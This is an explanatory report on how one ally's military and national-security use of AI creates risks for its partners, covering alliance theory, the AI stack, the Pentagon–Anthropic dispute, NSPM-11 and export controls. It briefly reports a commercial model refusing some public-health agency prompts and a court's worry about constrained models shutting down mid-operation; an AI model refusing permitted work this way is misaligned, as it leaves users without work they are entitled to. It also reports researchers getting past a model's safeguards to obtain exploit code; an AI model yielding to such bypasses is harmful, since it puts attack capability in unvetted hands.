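# How One Ally's Military and National-Security Use of AI Creates Risks for the Others

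## Allies, military AI and security spillovers

Many states rely on a stronger ally for part of their defence. Their plans assume that the ally's forces, intelligence and equipment will be available in a crisis, so the ally's military choices matter to them almost as much as their own. Those choices now include how to use artificial intelligence (AI). A government that brings AI into its armed forces and intelligence services, or lets its companies sell AI abroad, affects its partners' security as well as its own, usually without consulting them.

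One ally's military use of AI often benefits its partners, since a stronger protector deters attackers better. But the protector can cut them off from technology they have come to need, read their communications, pull them into a war or strengthen their enemies through trade. It may also decide that with AI it needs them less. Political scientists worked out most of the theory behind these effects before armies took much interest in AI. Glenn Snyder wrote about what allies fear from each other, Joanne Gowa about trade and military power, and Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman about states that control the hubs of global networks.

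### What armed forces use AI for

Public debate about military AI tends to focus on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no further human decision. Diplomats also focused on them for years, and the UN General Assembly took up the wider subject only in late 2024. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a 2025 report from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls autonomous weapons an "important yet narrow" field.

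Most military uses of AI are fairly ordinary. Drones and satellites deliver far more imagery than analysts can watch, so armed forces train software to flag the frames that show a vehicle or a missile site. Targeting software combines these detections with other data and proposes what to strike, and sometimes with which weapon. Planning staffs use AI to simulate operations and compare options. In cyber operations, AI agents search networks for weaknesses and exploit them. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a 2025 campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group left an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work to a commercial coding agent.

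None of these categories is new. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020) already listed intelligence analysis, logistics, cyber operations, command and control, and autonomous vehicles. But the ambition has grown. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the US Department of War (2026), called the Department of Defense until 2025, set up seven flagship projects. One develops ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled systems. Another builds AI agents to help commanders "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to hitting it). A third speeds up simulation.

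Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, describes AI as an enabler that makes other tasks and systems work better, rather than a military capability in itself. This matters for allies because a partner will find it harder to count the software inside its ally's intelligence analysis, headquarters and aircraft than to count its tanks, and harder to tell how much of the help it expects has come to depend on that software. The benefit is hard for the ally itself to measure too. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, argues that AI's effect on the military balance will depend on organisation, culture and doctrine as well as technology.

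### The AI stack

An AI system depends on several layers of supply, together called the AI stack. Chips do the calculations, and data centres house and power them. Cloud services rent this computing power to users over a network. A model is a program trained on data, and it takes in more data when it is used. Officers and analysts use the model through an application, which might show them a map with suggested targets.

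A state can control some layers of AI and depend on foreigners for others, so asking whether a country "has its own AI" makes little sense without saying which layer. Woodward and Rogoyski think that most states can control their data, how they deploy a model, and inference (running a model that has already been trained). Training frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) at the leaders' pace is out of reach for nearly everyone. By their figures, keeping up with the leaders costs 2 to 3.5 times as much as it did a year earlier, and two countries hold about 90% of the computing power behind such models.

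Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China producer states; every other country is a dependent state to some degree. A defence ministry can reduce its dependence by using an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters it can download and run on its own machines without the developer's permission. But it still needs chips, and it has to wait for someone else to train and release a better model.

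### Abandonment and entrapment

Allies face two opposite dangers. Abandonment occurs when an ally fails to help when help is due, and entrapment occurs when an ally drags its partner into a conflict in which the partner has little or no interest. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, credits both concepts to Michael Mandelbaum and uses "abandonment" narrowly, to mean breaking a specific promise rather than leaving the alliance or changing sides.

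Abandonment and entrapment pose a dilemma because the remedy for one makes the other worse. A state that fears abandonment can support its ally more firmly, but the ally may then grow bolder and start the conflict its partner wants to avoid. A state that fears entrapment can hold back, but the ally may then doubt its loyalty and look elsewhere. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) describe the problem in similar terms and argue that weaker allies in a crisis address both risks at once. They try to coordinate policy with the stronger partner, bring in other countries, and offer the adversary reasons to negotiate. This can look like wavering from outside, but the paper argues that weaker states do it to keep the alliance.

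How badly a state suffers from the dilemma depends on how much it needs its ally, and Snyder distinguishes direct from indirect dependence. The European members of NATO depended directly on the United States because they could not defend themselves without it. The United States did not need them for its own defence, but it depended on them indirectly because it had a strategic interest in containing Soviet power. That interest made abandonment less likely, which is partly why Snyder judged the dilemma milder in the Cold War than before 1914, when several great powers of similar strength could choose among partners. In those earlier years the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, could see that the tightening bloc around Germany was provoking it, but he could do little because conciliating Germany might have lost Britain the support of France and Russia.

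AI can change both direct and indirect dependence between allies. A small state that runs its headquarters on a larger ally's software becomes more directly dependent on that ally, so it has more to lose by refusing to follow it. If AI allows the larger state to hold off a common rival with less help, the larger state's indirect dependence shrinks, which weakens one of the better reasons to expect it to come to the smaller one's aid.

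Scholars disagree about how often entrapment leads to war. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that no one has identified a case in which a US commitment emboldened an ally to behave aggressively and the United States then had to fight for that ally. It does find a weaker effect, entanglement, in which concern for reputation or for an ally's interests played some part in American decisions to fight. This is useful evidence about the strong partner, which can write conditions into its promises, but it cannot show how often a weak partner ends up in the strong one's wars.

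### Trade and security externalities

An externality is an effect of a decision on someone who took no part in it, such as the effect of a factory's smoke on its neighbours. Joanne Gowa treated military power as an externality of trade. When two countries trade, each can specialise in what it does best, and both end up with more to spend, some of which can go to their armed forces. The companies doing the trading have no reason to take this into account, but their governments do, because the gains can strengthen an ally's forces or an adversary's.

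*Power Politics and International Trade* (Gowa and Mansfield, 1993) concluded that free trade is more likely within alliances than across them, which the data moderately support. *Defense Pacts and International Trade* (Long, 2003) noted that earlier studies had found inconsistent results on whether alliances increase trade at all. More recently, *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated that NATO membership increases trade between members by 12 to 27% in the long run.

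The CSIS piece also reports the best counterweight to Gowa's argument, a new study by Ling Feng and colleagues in which a doubling of trade between two countries reduced their probability of armed conflict by roughly 30%. If that is right, trade with a rival both strengthens the rival and makes a fight less likely. Which effect is larger probably depends on what the two countries trade. Trade in wheat or furniture strengthens a rival's military indirectly, by making the country richer. AI chips and models are dual-use, meaning that they have civilian and military uses, so a rival can also put them directly into a weapon or a military headquarters.

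Gowa's theory concerns a state weighing its own trade, but alliances add a third party. Suppose that state A sells AI to state R, which threatens A's ally B. A earns revenue that it can weigh against the danger. B, which may be much closer to R, faces the danger without receiving the revenue or deciding on the sale. In this report, a security externality is the effect of one state's economic or military activity on the security of another state that did not decide on it. Such effects can also be positive, as when A's AI industry makes A a better protector of B.

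### Chokepoints and panopticons

Gowa treats traders as roughly interchangeable, but the participants in many modern networks are not, because most traffic runs through a few hubs. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain why hubs form. Newcomers to a network tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections. A service often becomes more useful as more people use it, and the firms at the centre learn faster than the rest. Once a hub has formed, its users lose out by leaving unless everyone else leaves too.

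Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send each other payment instructions. In the 1970s a large New York bank was developing its own system, and its European and American competitors worried about becoming dependent on it. They built a shared one instead, with headquarters near Brussels. In 1977 SWIFT served about 500 firms in 22 countries. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and had itself become a hub that almost nobody could avoid.

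Companies create hubs for efficiency and profit, but a state with legal or physical power over a hub can use it to gather information or put pressure on others. Farrell and Newman call the power to see what passes through the hub the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. They call the power to limit or punish others' use of the hub the "chokepoint effect".

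To exploit a hub on its territory, a state also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies concerned, and these differ from one field to the next. In finance, the United States could monitor other countries and cut them off through SWIFT as long as its allies agreed. On the internet, as Farrell and Newman saw it in 2019, it could monitor other countries without its allies' consent but had no domestic institutions for cutting them off.

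Frontier AI gives the United States more leverage than it had in either case. The leading American companies are under its jurisdiction alone, as on the internet, and export-control law lets it cut off foreign users, which it had no means of doing in the internet case. In June 2026, it required licences for foreign use of two of Anthropic's models, and users in allied countries lost access. The panopticon effect also applies, at least in principle, because a ministry that sends questions to a model in an American data centre sends them through a hub under American jurisdiction. What the US government can then read depends on law, contract and encryption.

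Farrell and Newman wrote mostly about adversaries as targets, but their article also covers harm to allies. It opens with the 2018 American sanctions on Iran, many of which fell on foreign firms, and the protests of European governments.

A country needs more than a technological lead to control a chokepoint. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) sets three conditions: one country or a group of close allies must hold a dominant share of the market, buyers must have no short-term substitute, and the state applying the pressure must suffer little harm itself. Frontier models meet these conditions only in part, because open-weight models are available as weaker substitutes, and each cut-off gives customers a reason to switch to them. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ally that switches may end up relying on the technology of the state it wants protection from.

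### A simple model of an ally's security

A small equation helps to show how these effects can pull against each other. The numbers below are invented, and the units are arbitrary points of military strength. Let the security of state B be

S = b + c·a − r

where b is B's own strength, a is its ally's strength, c is the share of the ally's strength that B can count on, and r is the strength of B's rival. The share c covers a good deal. It falls if the ally becomes less willing to help, and also if the ally is willing but has its forces tied up elsewhere.

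If a = 100 and c = 0.5, the ally contributes 50 points to B's security. The ally then adopts AI and gains 20 points. The rival gains 6 points by copying some of the technology or building up its own forces in response.

| | a | c | Ally's contribution (c·a) | Rise in r | Change in B's security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally and rival both gain | 120 | 0.50 | 60 | 6 | +4 |
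| The same, and c slips | 120 | 0.45 | 54 | 6 | −2 |

If c stays at 0.5, B receives 10 of the ally's 20 points and loses 6 to the stronger rival, for a net gain of 4. If c falls to 0.45, the ally's contribution rises by only 4 points, and after the same loss of 6, B is worse off by 2.

This small drop in c has a large effect because c applies to all of the ally's strength, not just the part that AI added. Five percentage points of 120 is 6, as much as the rival's entire gain. B breaks even when c·120 = 56, or c ≈ 0.467, so a drop of little more than three percentage points eliminates the benefit. Conversely, if AI made the ally more willing or more able to help, and c rose to 0.55, B would gain 10 points instead of 4.

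The ally's position, measured simply as its own strength minus the rival's, improves by 14 points whether or not c falls. A government looking only at its own security would therefore go ahead in both cases, including the one that leaves B worse off. That harm to B is an externality, and it requires no ill will on the ally's part. B's objections may sound ungrateful to a government that has just become 20 points stronger.

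The equation leaves out several of the dangers, however. It treats all of b as B's own strength, though B may need the ally's permission to use part of it. If 5 points of b run on the ally's models and the ally withdraws access, the gain of 4 in the middle case becomes a loss of 1. The equation also omits the harm from spying. If an ally uses its new AI tools to read B's communications or break into B's networks, the equation includes the ally's higher a but not B's loss.

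The largest omission is the chance that B will have to fight. S describes only a balance of forces, and the two can move in opposite directions. Lin-Greenberg suggests that AI might allow leaders to launch operations that previously looked too inefficient or too dangerous for their own troops. An ally with this option may be readier to come to B's rescue, which raises c, but also readier to start a conflict in B's neighbourhood.

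## How commercial AI becomes military capability

In the example above, the ally gained 20 points of strength from AI. During the Cold War, the technology behind such gains usually began in government laboratories and defence companies and later spread to civilian industry. GPS, the semiconductor and the internet all took this route, called spin-off. AI mostly moves the other way, which is called spin-on. Companies build general-purpose models for programmers and office workers, and armed forces then adapt them. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, traces the change to the years after the Cold War, when defence spending fell and commercial firms took over most of the innovation.

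A partner state has to watch its ally's AI companies as well as its defence ministry. In 2026 a disagreement over one company's terms of use led the Pentagon to start removing a leading AI model from its classified networks.

### From release to use

That model was Claude, made by the San Francisco company Anthropic. Its route into the military is unusually well documented because Anthropic sued, and both sides had to explain to judges how deployment works. Much of the detail is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

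Anthropic protects the public version of Claude in three ways: it trains the model to follow human values, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes block it, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. These protections can obstruct government work. In 2025, the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. For national-security customers, Anthropic made separate models called Claude Gov, which the Pentagon has used since March 2025. A monitor on these models records risk scores, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

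The model must then run on a government cloud that officials have certified for sensitive data. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which handles federal purchasing, cleared Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work. The company also needs its own clearance to support classified projects. Vetting Anthropic for one took 18 months, which is several generations of models. Even a newcomer with an excellent product would have to wait about as long, unless it sold through a company that already had clearance.

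A company goes through the vetting once, but every new model has to be tested. Developers cannot patch a model like ordinary software, so they train a replacement. The cloud provider and the Pentagon then test it on prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with earlier baselines and with human answers. Testing can be slow even for unclassified work. In June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach the Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) described as months of security testing.

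Classified work takes place on networks cut off from the public internet, so someone has to install the model inside them, on computers in secure buildings. These computers are evidently in short supply. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on national-security AI that President Trump signed in June, orders a plan to give every national-security agency adequate computing, including new high-security facilities. Once the model is installed, the developer's part is largely over. The district court accepted Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts or alter or shut down a deployed model. An ally that uses an American model over the internet does not have this protection against the developer seeing its prompts or changing or shutting down the model.

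An installed model cannot use yesterday's satellite images until someone connects it to the databases that hold them. Armed forces keep their data on separate networks with different levels of secrecy, and each connection between them is a security risk. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to begin exchanges of data and models across several of these networks. This deadline suggests such exchanges were still rare, though there is less public evidence about this stage than about the testing.

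For operations, a contractor usually builds the model into an application. The American company Palantir makes the best-known of these, the Maven Smart System, which combines data and AI tools for intelligence, planning and targeting. It shares its name with Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to speed up its adoption of AI. When reporters revealed in 2018 that Google was helping with the project, employees walked out and the company limited its involvement. Bego notes that by 2026 several large technology companies were taking part openly.

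Building a model into a contractor's software also puts another company between the developer and the military, which creates more room for misunderstanding. An Anthropic executive commented to a military software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation. The Pentagon took the comment as an objection, and it became one of the official reasons for declaring Anthropic a risk, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told officials that Anthropic did not object.

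The last step is use. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to its three million staff in December 2025. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a senior official's count from September, and *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports how many use it heavily. These figures measure adoption and don't show that the forces plan or fight any better. Someone who drafts a leave request with the portal counts as a user. A model that passes every security test can also still give a mistaken or skewed answer, which matters more when it acts with little supervision.

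### Contracts and the 2026 strategy

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon made its first large agreements with developers of frontier models. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI each signed an agreement for up to $200 million, though the actual payments may be much lower. Anthropic's, signed in July, was to run for two years.

Commercial customers and investors have paid for nearly all of the capability that the armed forces are now adopting. The four agreements are worth at most $800 million. By Bego's figures, the largest American cloud companies spent over $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025, nearly 400 times as much. Bego also cites an earlier estimate of $53 billion in Pentagon contracts with big technology firms between 2018 and 2022, but that averages about $11 billion a year, a small fraction of what the industry now spends.

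On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued the AI strategy that set up the seven flagship projects. The strategy also required every Pentagon contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use", so suppliers could no longer prohibit uses that the law allows.

In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* gives neither the companies' names nor any sums, so the deals are hard to compare with those of 2025. The Pentagon added models to its unclassified portal more slowly. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini there only on 31 August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Bego's April paper already listed them there, along with Claude, apparently because Bego mistook signed deals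 for working software.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Claude was missing from GenAI.mil because negotiations over adding it had broken down. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was already looser than its public one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When the talks began in the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

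Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the law decide how the military operates, and that no supplier should have a veto. Both are serious arguments. A commander cannot plan an operation around software whose maker may object halfway through. But limiting the military to lawful uses is a weak safeguard if the law has not caught up with the technology, and a developer may know better than its customer where a model fails.

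At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of its model. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk. He also mentioned the opposite option, which was to use the Defense Production Act to treat the company as essential and compel it to supply the model without restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the US military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic.

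Accounts give different dates for the designation because it happened in stages. On 27 February Hegseth directed his department to make it. He signed the formal determination, a decision memorandum, on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter, also dated 3 March, on 4 March. Press reports followed over the next two days. The legal date is 3 March, which is also the date the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April gives for the decision under review.

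Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | First law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Second law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| First decision | 26 March: designation and bans blocked for the time being | 8 April: request to suspend the designation refused |
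| Main ruling | 27 August: designation and bans unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 to 1 |

The spring decisions left Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but free to work for other agencies, as MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported. Defence contractors could use Claude except in work for the Pentagon.

In her August ruling, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The first law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national-security system, and the evidence that Anthropic posed such a risk was thin. The Pentagon made its whole case in a four-page memorandum written after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. It suggested that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, a claim the government later largely abandoned. On 4 March, the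 day after the designation, the official who wrote the memorandum was still negotiating with Amodei by email and thought they were "very close".

The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, with Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoting Judge Gregory Katsas. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

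The two rulings conflict less on the technology than they seem to. A model can refuse a task because of how its developer trained it, without a back door or any intervention by the company, as the public-health agency found. However, the agency was using the commercial version, Claude Gov had received only praise for its performance, and the Pentagon tests each model before use. So the danger Katsas described is possible, but the evidence for it in Claude Gov looks weak. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on broader grounds, arguing that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty even if it never exercises that control.

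On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The designation under the second law stands, and Lin's ruling against the first designation and the wider bans was in effect when the appeals court ruled.

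The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. On 5 March it gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, a deadline of 1 September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the classified work was still being moved. Litigation may explain part of the delay. But if the world's richest military needs about seven months to change its model supplier, even with several others ready to replace it, a smaller ally should not expect to manage the change during a crisis.

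Allies had other reasons to follow the dispute. Anthropic's surveillance limit protected Americans but not citizens of allied countries such as Germany or South Korea. Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which Lin's ruling blocked, made no exception for foreign firms. Read literally, the ban would have forced any European arms maker that sells to the US military to stop using Claude, even on work for its own government.

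### NSPM-11

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, between the first court decisions and the main rulings. It replaced a memorandum of President Biden's that, according to the White House, had left the forces dependent on single vendors. The new policy has four pillars:

- Adoption: agencies are to make the most advanced frontier models widely available to national-security staff without delay.
- Adaptation: they are to use commercial or open-source technology from many suppliers, and build or customise their own where security or the mission requires it.
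- Assurance: systems must be reliable, controllable and tested.
- Accountability: commanders and agency heads answer for lawful use, and the government may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

The provisions that address these problems gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors. The stated aim is to close the gap that accreditation creates between the models the public can use and those national-security staff can use.

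The other is the rule against disabling, part of the assurance pillar. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system the forces depend on. No one may materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule changes little for a model installed on the Pentagon's own machines, if Lin's account of the technology is right. It matters more for systems that a company hosts itself. "Prevent use" might also cover limits written into a contract, in which case Anthropic's two prohibitions would violate the rule.

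The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly violated the policy, with exceptions of at most a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects the four pillars to become contract requirements. Civil-liberties groups were unimpressed by the promises on surveillance, which EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls "lip service". As written, the promises go no further than existing law, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over whether existing law was enough.

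The White House's text mentions allies in only one paragraph, which directs the Secretary of State to draw up a strategy for engaging them and sharing intelligence about threatening foreign AI. The text does not address allied access to American models. It discusses interoperability, the ability of different forces' systems to work together, only for US agencies' own systems.

The rule against disabling is meant to protect American forces from a company or an enemy. An allied defence minister could adopt it almost word for word, but would need to add the US government, which might order a company to stop supplying the American software the ally runs.

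### The flow back to civilian industry

Military spending on AI still produces civilian spin-offs. A defence ministry that buys AI gives a young company income and a first large customer, and gives engineers a reason to settle nearby. Some of what the company learns also has civilian uses. Bego thinks this could help middle-sized countries catch up.

Defence spending and investment are growing fast. By some estimates, defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than double the total for all of 2024. Bego puts all private defence investment in 2025 at over $48 billion, but the report cited for that figure came out in August of that year, so the figure is rough at best. EU members spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly twice as much as ten years earlier. Venture investment in dual-use AI in the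 EU rose by around 80% in a year, and Europe gained at least five specialist defence-technology funds, bringing the total to 13.

But Europe started from a low base. Investment in defence technology is still about three times higher in the United States than in all the European NATO countries together, and European start-ups struggle to attract the large later rounds of funding they need to grow. The gap with the commercial AI industry is even wider, since the whole $7.7 billion is less than 3% of what the big American cloud companies spent on infrastructure in the same year. Defence money on this scale can pay for a good drone company or a good targeting system, but not for a frontier model.

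Israel and South Korea show that sustained military demand can build strong industries. One index ranks Israel's AI industry seventh in the world, although the country is 29th by GDP, and many of its technology workers have served in its armed forces. South Korea drew its large corporations into arms production and became an important arms exporter. But both countries have lived under military threat for decades, and it is not obvious that Belgium could get the same results through procurement spending alone. Ukraine may be the more useful model. Its companies test their products at the front and, according to several reports that Bego cites, its drones and AI systems routinely outperform Western ones.

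This gives dependent states something of their own to offer their allies. Ukrainian specialists have helped the US military defend against Iranian drones. An ally that supplies a capability the stronger partner needs is harder to ignore, and in Snyder's terms their dependence becomes more mutual.

### A security matter for every buyer

American officials have long argued that buying from a Chinese technology company means dealing with the Chinese state. They treat nearly all Chinese technology as dual-use because China, under its policy of civil–military fusion, expects private firms to help modernise its armed forces. Bego suggests that foreign customers may start to see other countries' companies the same way and wonder whether the products they buy depend on the strategic aims of the supplier's government.

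When an AI company takes on military work, the government becomes a customer that can impose secrecy, restrict exports and shut the company out of other business. The company then finds it hard to refuse what the government asks. Foreign buyers cannot see those requests, so they have to judge the supplier by the government's interests as well as the company's own. This applies even when the buyer is a hospital or a bank, because the same company, and often the same underlying model, serves both civilian and military users.

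Anthropic's experience supports the claim about cost. The company told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, many times the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. The government's leverage came from everyone else who does business with it. Over a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with the company.

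But the same case is the best evidence against treating American companies as arms of the state. Anthropic refused, stayed in business, and won in one of two courts, with the district court striking down orders from the president and a cabinet secretary. That gives buyers of American AI some protection, but less than they might hope for, because Anthropic was defending its own rights and its limits on two uses, and nobody was in court on behalf of a foreign customer.

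The usual reply is that allies get cheaper and better tools this way. The argument is strong on cost, because American investors and customers have already paid to develop the models and an ally pays only to use them. Almost no ally could afford to build an equivalent at home. The world's largest military has also tested the tools, and several vendors compete to sell them. Common software can help allied forces work together too, which is part of the case for NATO's own version of Maven. Bego, who is sympathetic to sovereign AI, concedes that national systems built for self-reliance may be incompatible.

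The reply says little about control, though, and how much control matters depends on the task. Suppose that a foreign tool adds g points to a state's strength while it works. If the supplier withdraws it in a crisis, the state ends up L points worse off than if it had never adopted the tool, because its staff no longer know how to do the job without it. If p is the chance of withdrawal in a crisis, the tool is worth having on average when

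(1 − p)·g > p·L, or p < g / (g + L)

With invented values of g = 5 and L = 10, the state should accept the tool only if the chance of withdrawal is below one in three. If it keeps practising its old methods and L falls to 1, it can accept a chance of up to five in six. L is probably small for translation or spare-parts planning, so the cheap American tool is an easy choice. L could be very large for command and targeting, where a general-purpose model is hardest to replace at short notice.

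## How a supplier state can cut off an ally's access

In the last calculation, p was the chance that a supplier withdraws a tool in a crisis. A defence ministry can't look up p, but it can ask how a withdrawal would happen and whether anything like it has happened before. The answers vary widely between layers of the AI stack. Denying chips to an ally slows it down over years, while an order to switch off a model can take effect the same evening.

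### Means of denial

The table separates what suppliers had done to partners by November 2026 from what partners only feared. Some cases involve aircraft or satellites because AI models are too new to have much of a record.

| Layer | What has happened | What is only feared |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A US rule of 2025 put some allies under import caps, but never took full effect | Refusal of chips to an ally in a crisis |
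| Cloud services | No comparable case | An order to drop an allied government as a customer |
| Model access | Worldwide loss of two American models for 18 days in 2026 | A cut aimed at one ally in wartime |
| Updates | French control over changes to India's Rafale jets | An ally stuck with an old model while its enemies move on |
| Speed and quality | Slower satellite links in Ukraine in 2026 | Secret loss of accuracy in a model |
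| Data | Gaps in intelligence for Ukraine, and no commercial images of Iran | A cut that lasts for a whole war |

The US Commerce Department controls foreign sales of the most advanced AI chips through export licences. Refusing a licence stops new purchases, but the chips already in an ally's data centre keep working. The most ambitious scheme was the AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, days before it left office. Woodward and Rogoyski describe three tiers, in which eighteen close allies received preferential access, countries under arms embargoes received almost none, and everyone else faced caps on the computing power they could import. Some of the capped countries were American allies, and they objected. The rule also introduced the first export controls on model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which applied to closed models trained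 with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations began, and did not replace it. The rule therefore did no direct harm to any ally, but it showed that a US government was prepared to rank them. Delivery queues can also rank allies, with less publicity, and a country at the back of the queue has no refusal to appeal against. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) argues that geopolitics as well as commerce decided which countries got Nvidia's Blackwell chips first in late 2025.

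An ally that rents computing from an American cloud company can lose access faster than one that owns its machines, because the company controls them. Until 2026, the US government's legal power to order such a cutoff looked limited. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. A bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 would give the department this power, but in June the department acted as if it already had it.

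An ally that installs a model on its own computers still needs new versions from the supplier. Gupta compares this with India's French-made Rafale fighters. France kept the source code for the radar, the mission computer and the electronic-warfare equipment, so India needs French permission for any substantial change, including fitting its own weapons. India can at least fly the same aircraft for decades, whereas an ally that had to keep the same AI model for 18 months would fall badly behind. Woodward and Rogoyski cite tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in which the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model 18 months earlier.

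A slow loss of quality is the hardest kind of denial to detect. In what Gupta calls a "soft kill switch", the supplier delays answers, makes them less accurate or substitutes an older model, and denies having done anything. Networks slow down and models make mistakes anyway, so the customer may never be sure of the cause. Some of the technology needed for this is already in use for innocent reasons. When Anthropic's safeguards block a request to one of its strongest models, the company sends it to a weaker one and tells the user. Without that notice, the user would get a worse answer with no explanation. No supplier is known to have done this secretly to an ally, but the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis.

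### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for repairing important software.

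Foreign defenders at some 200 institutions in 15 countries had already received access to an earlier version, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026). The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the EU had just negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

Then researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them. When the administration heard of this, it tried unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to pause the release, an official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before providing either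 model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Violations would bring financial and civil penalties.

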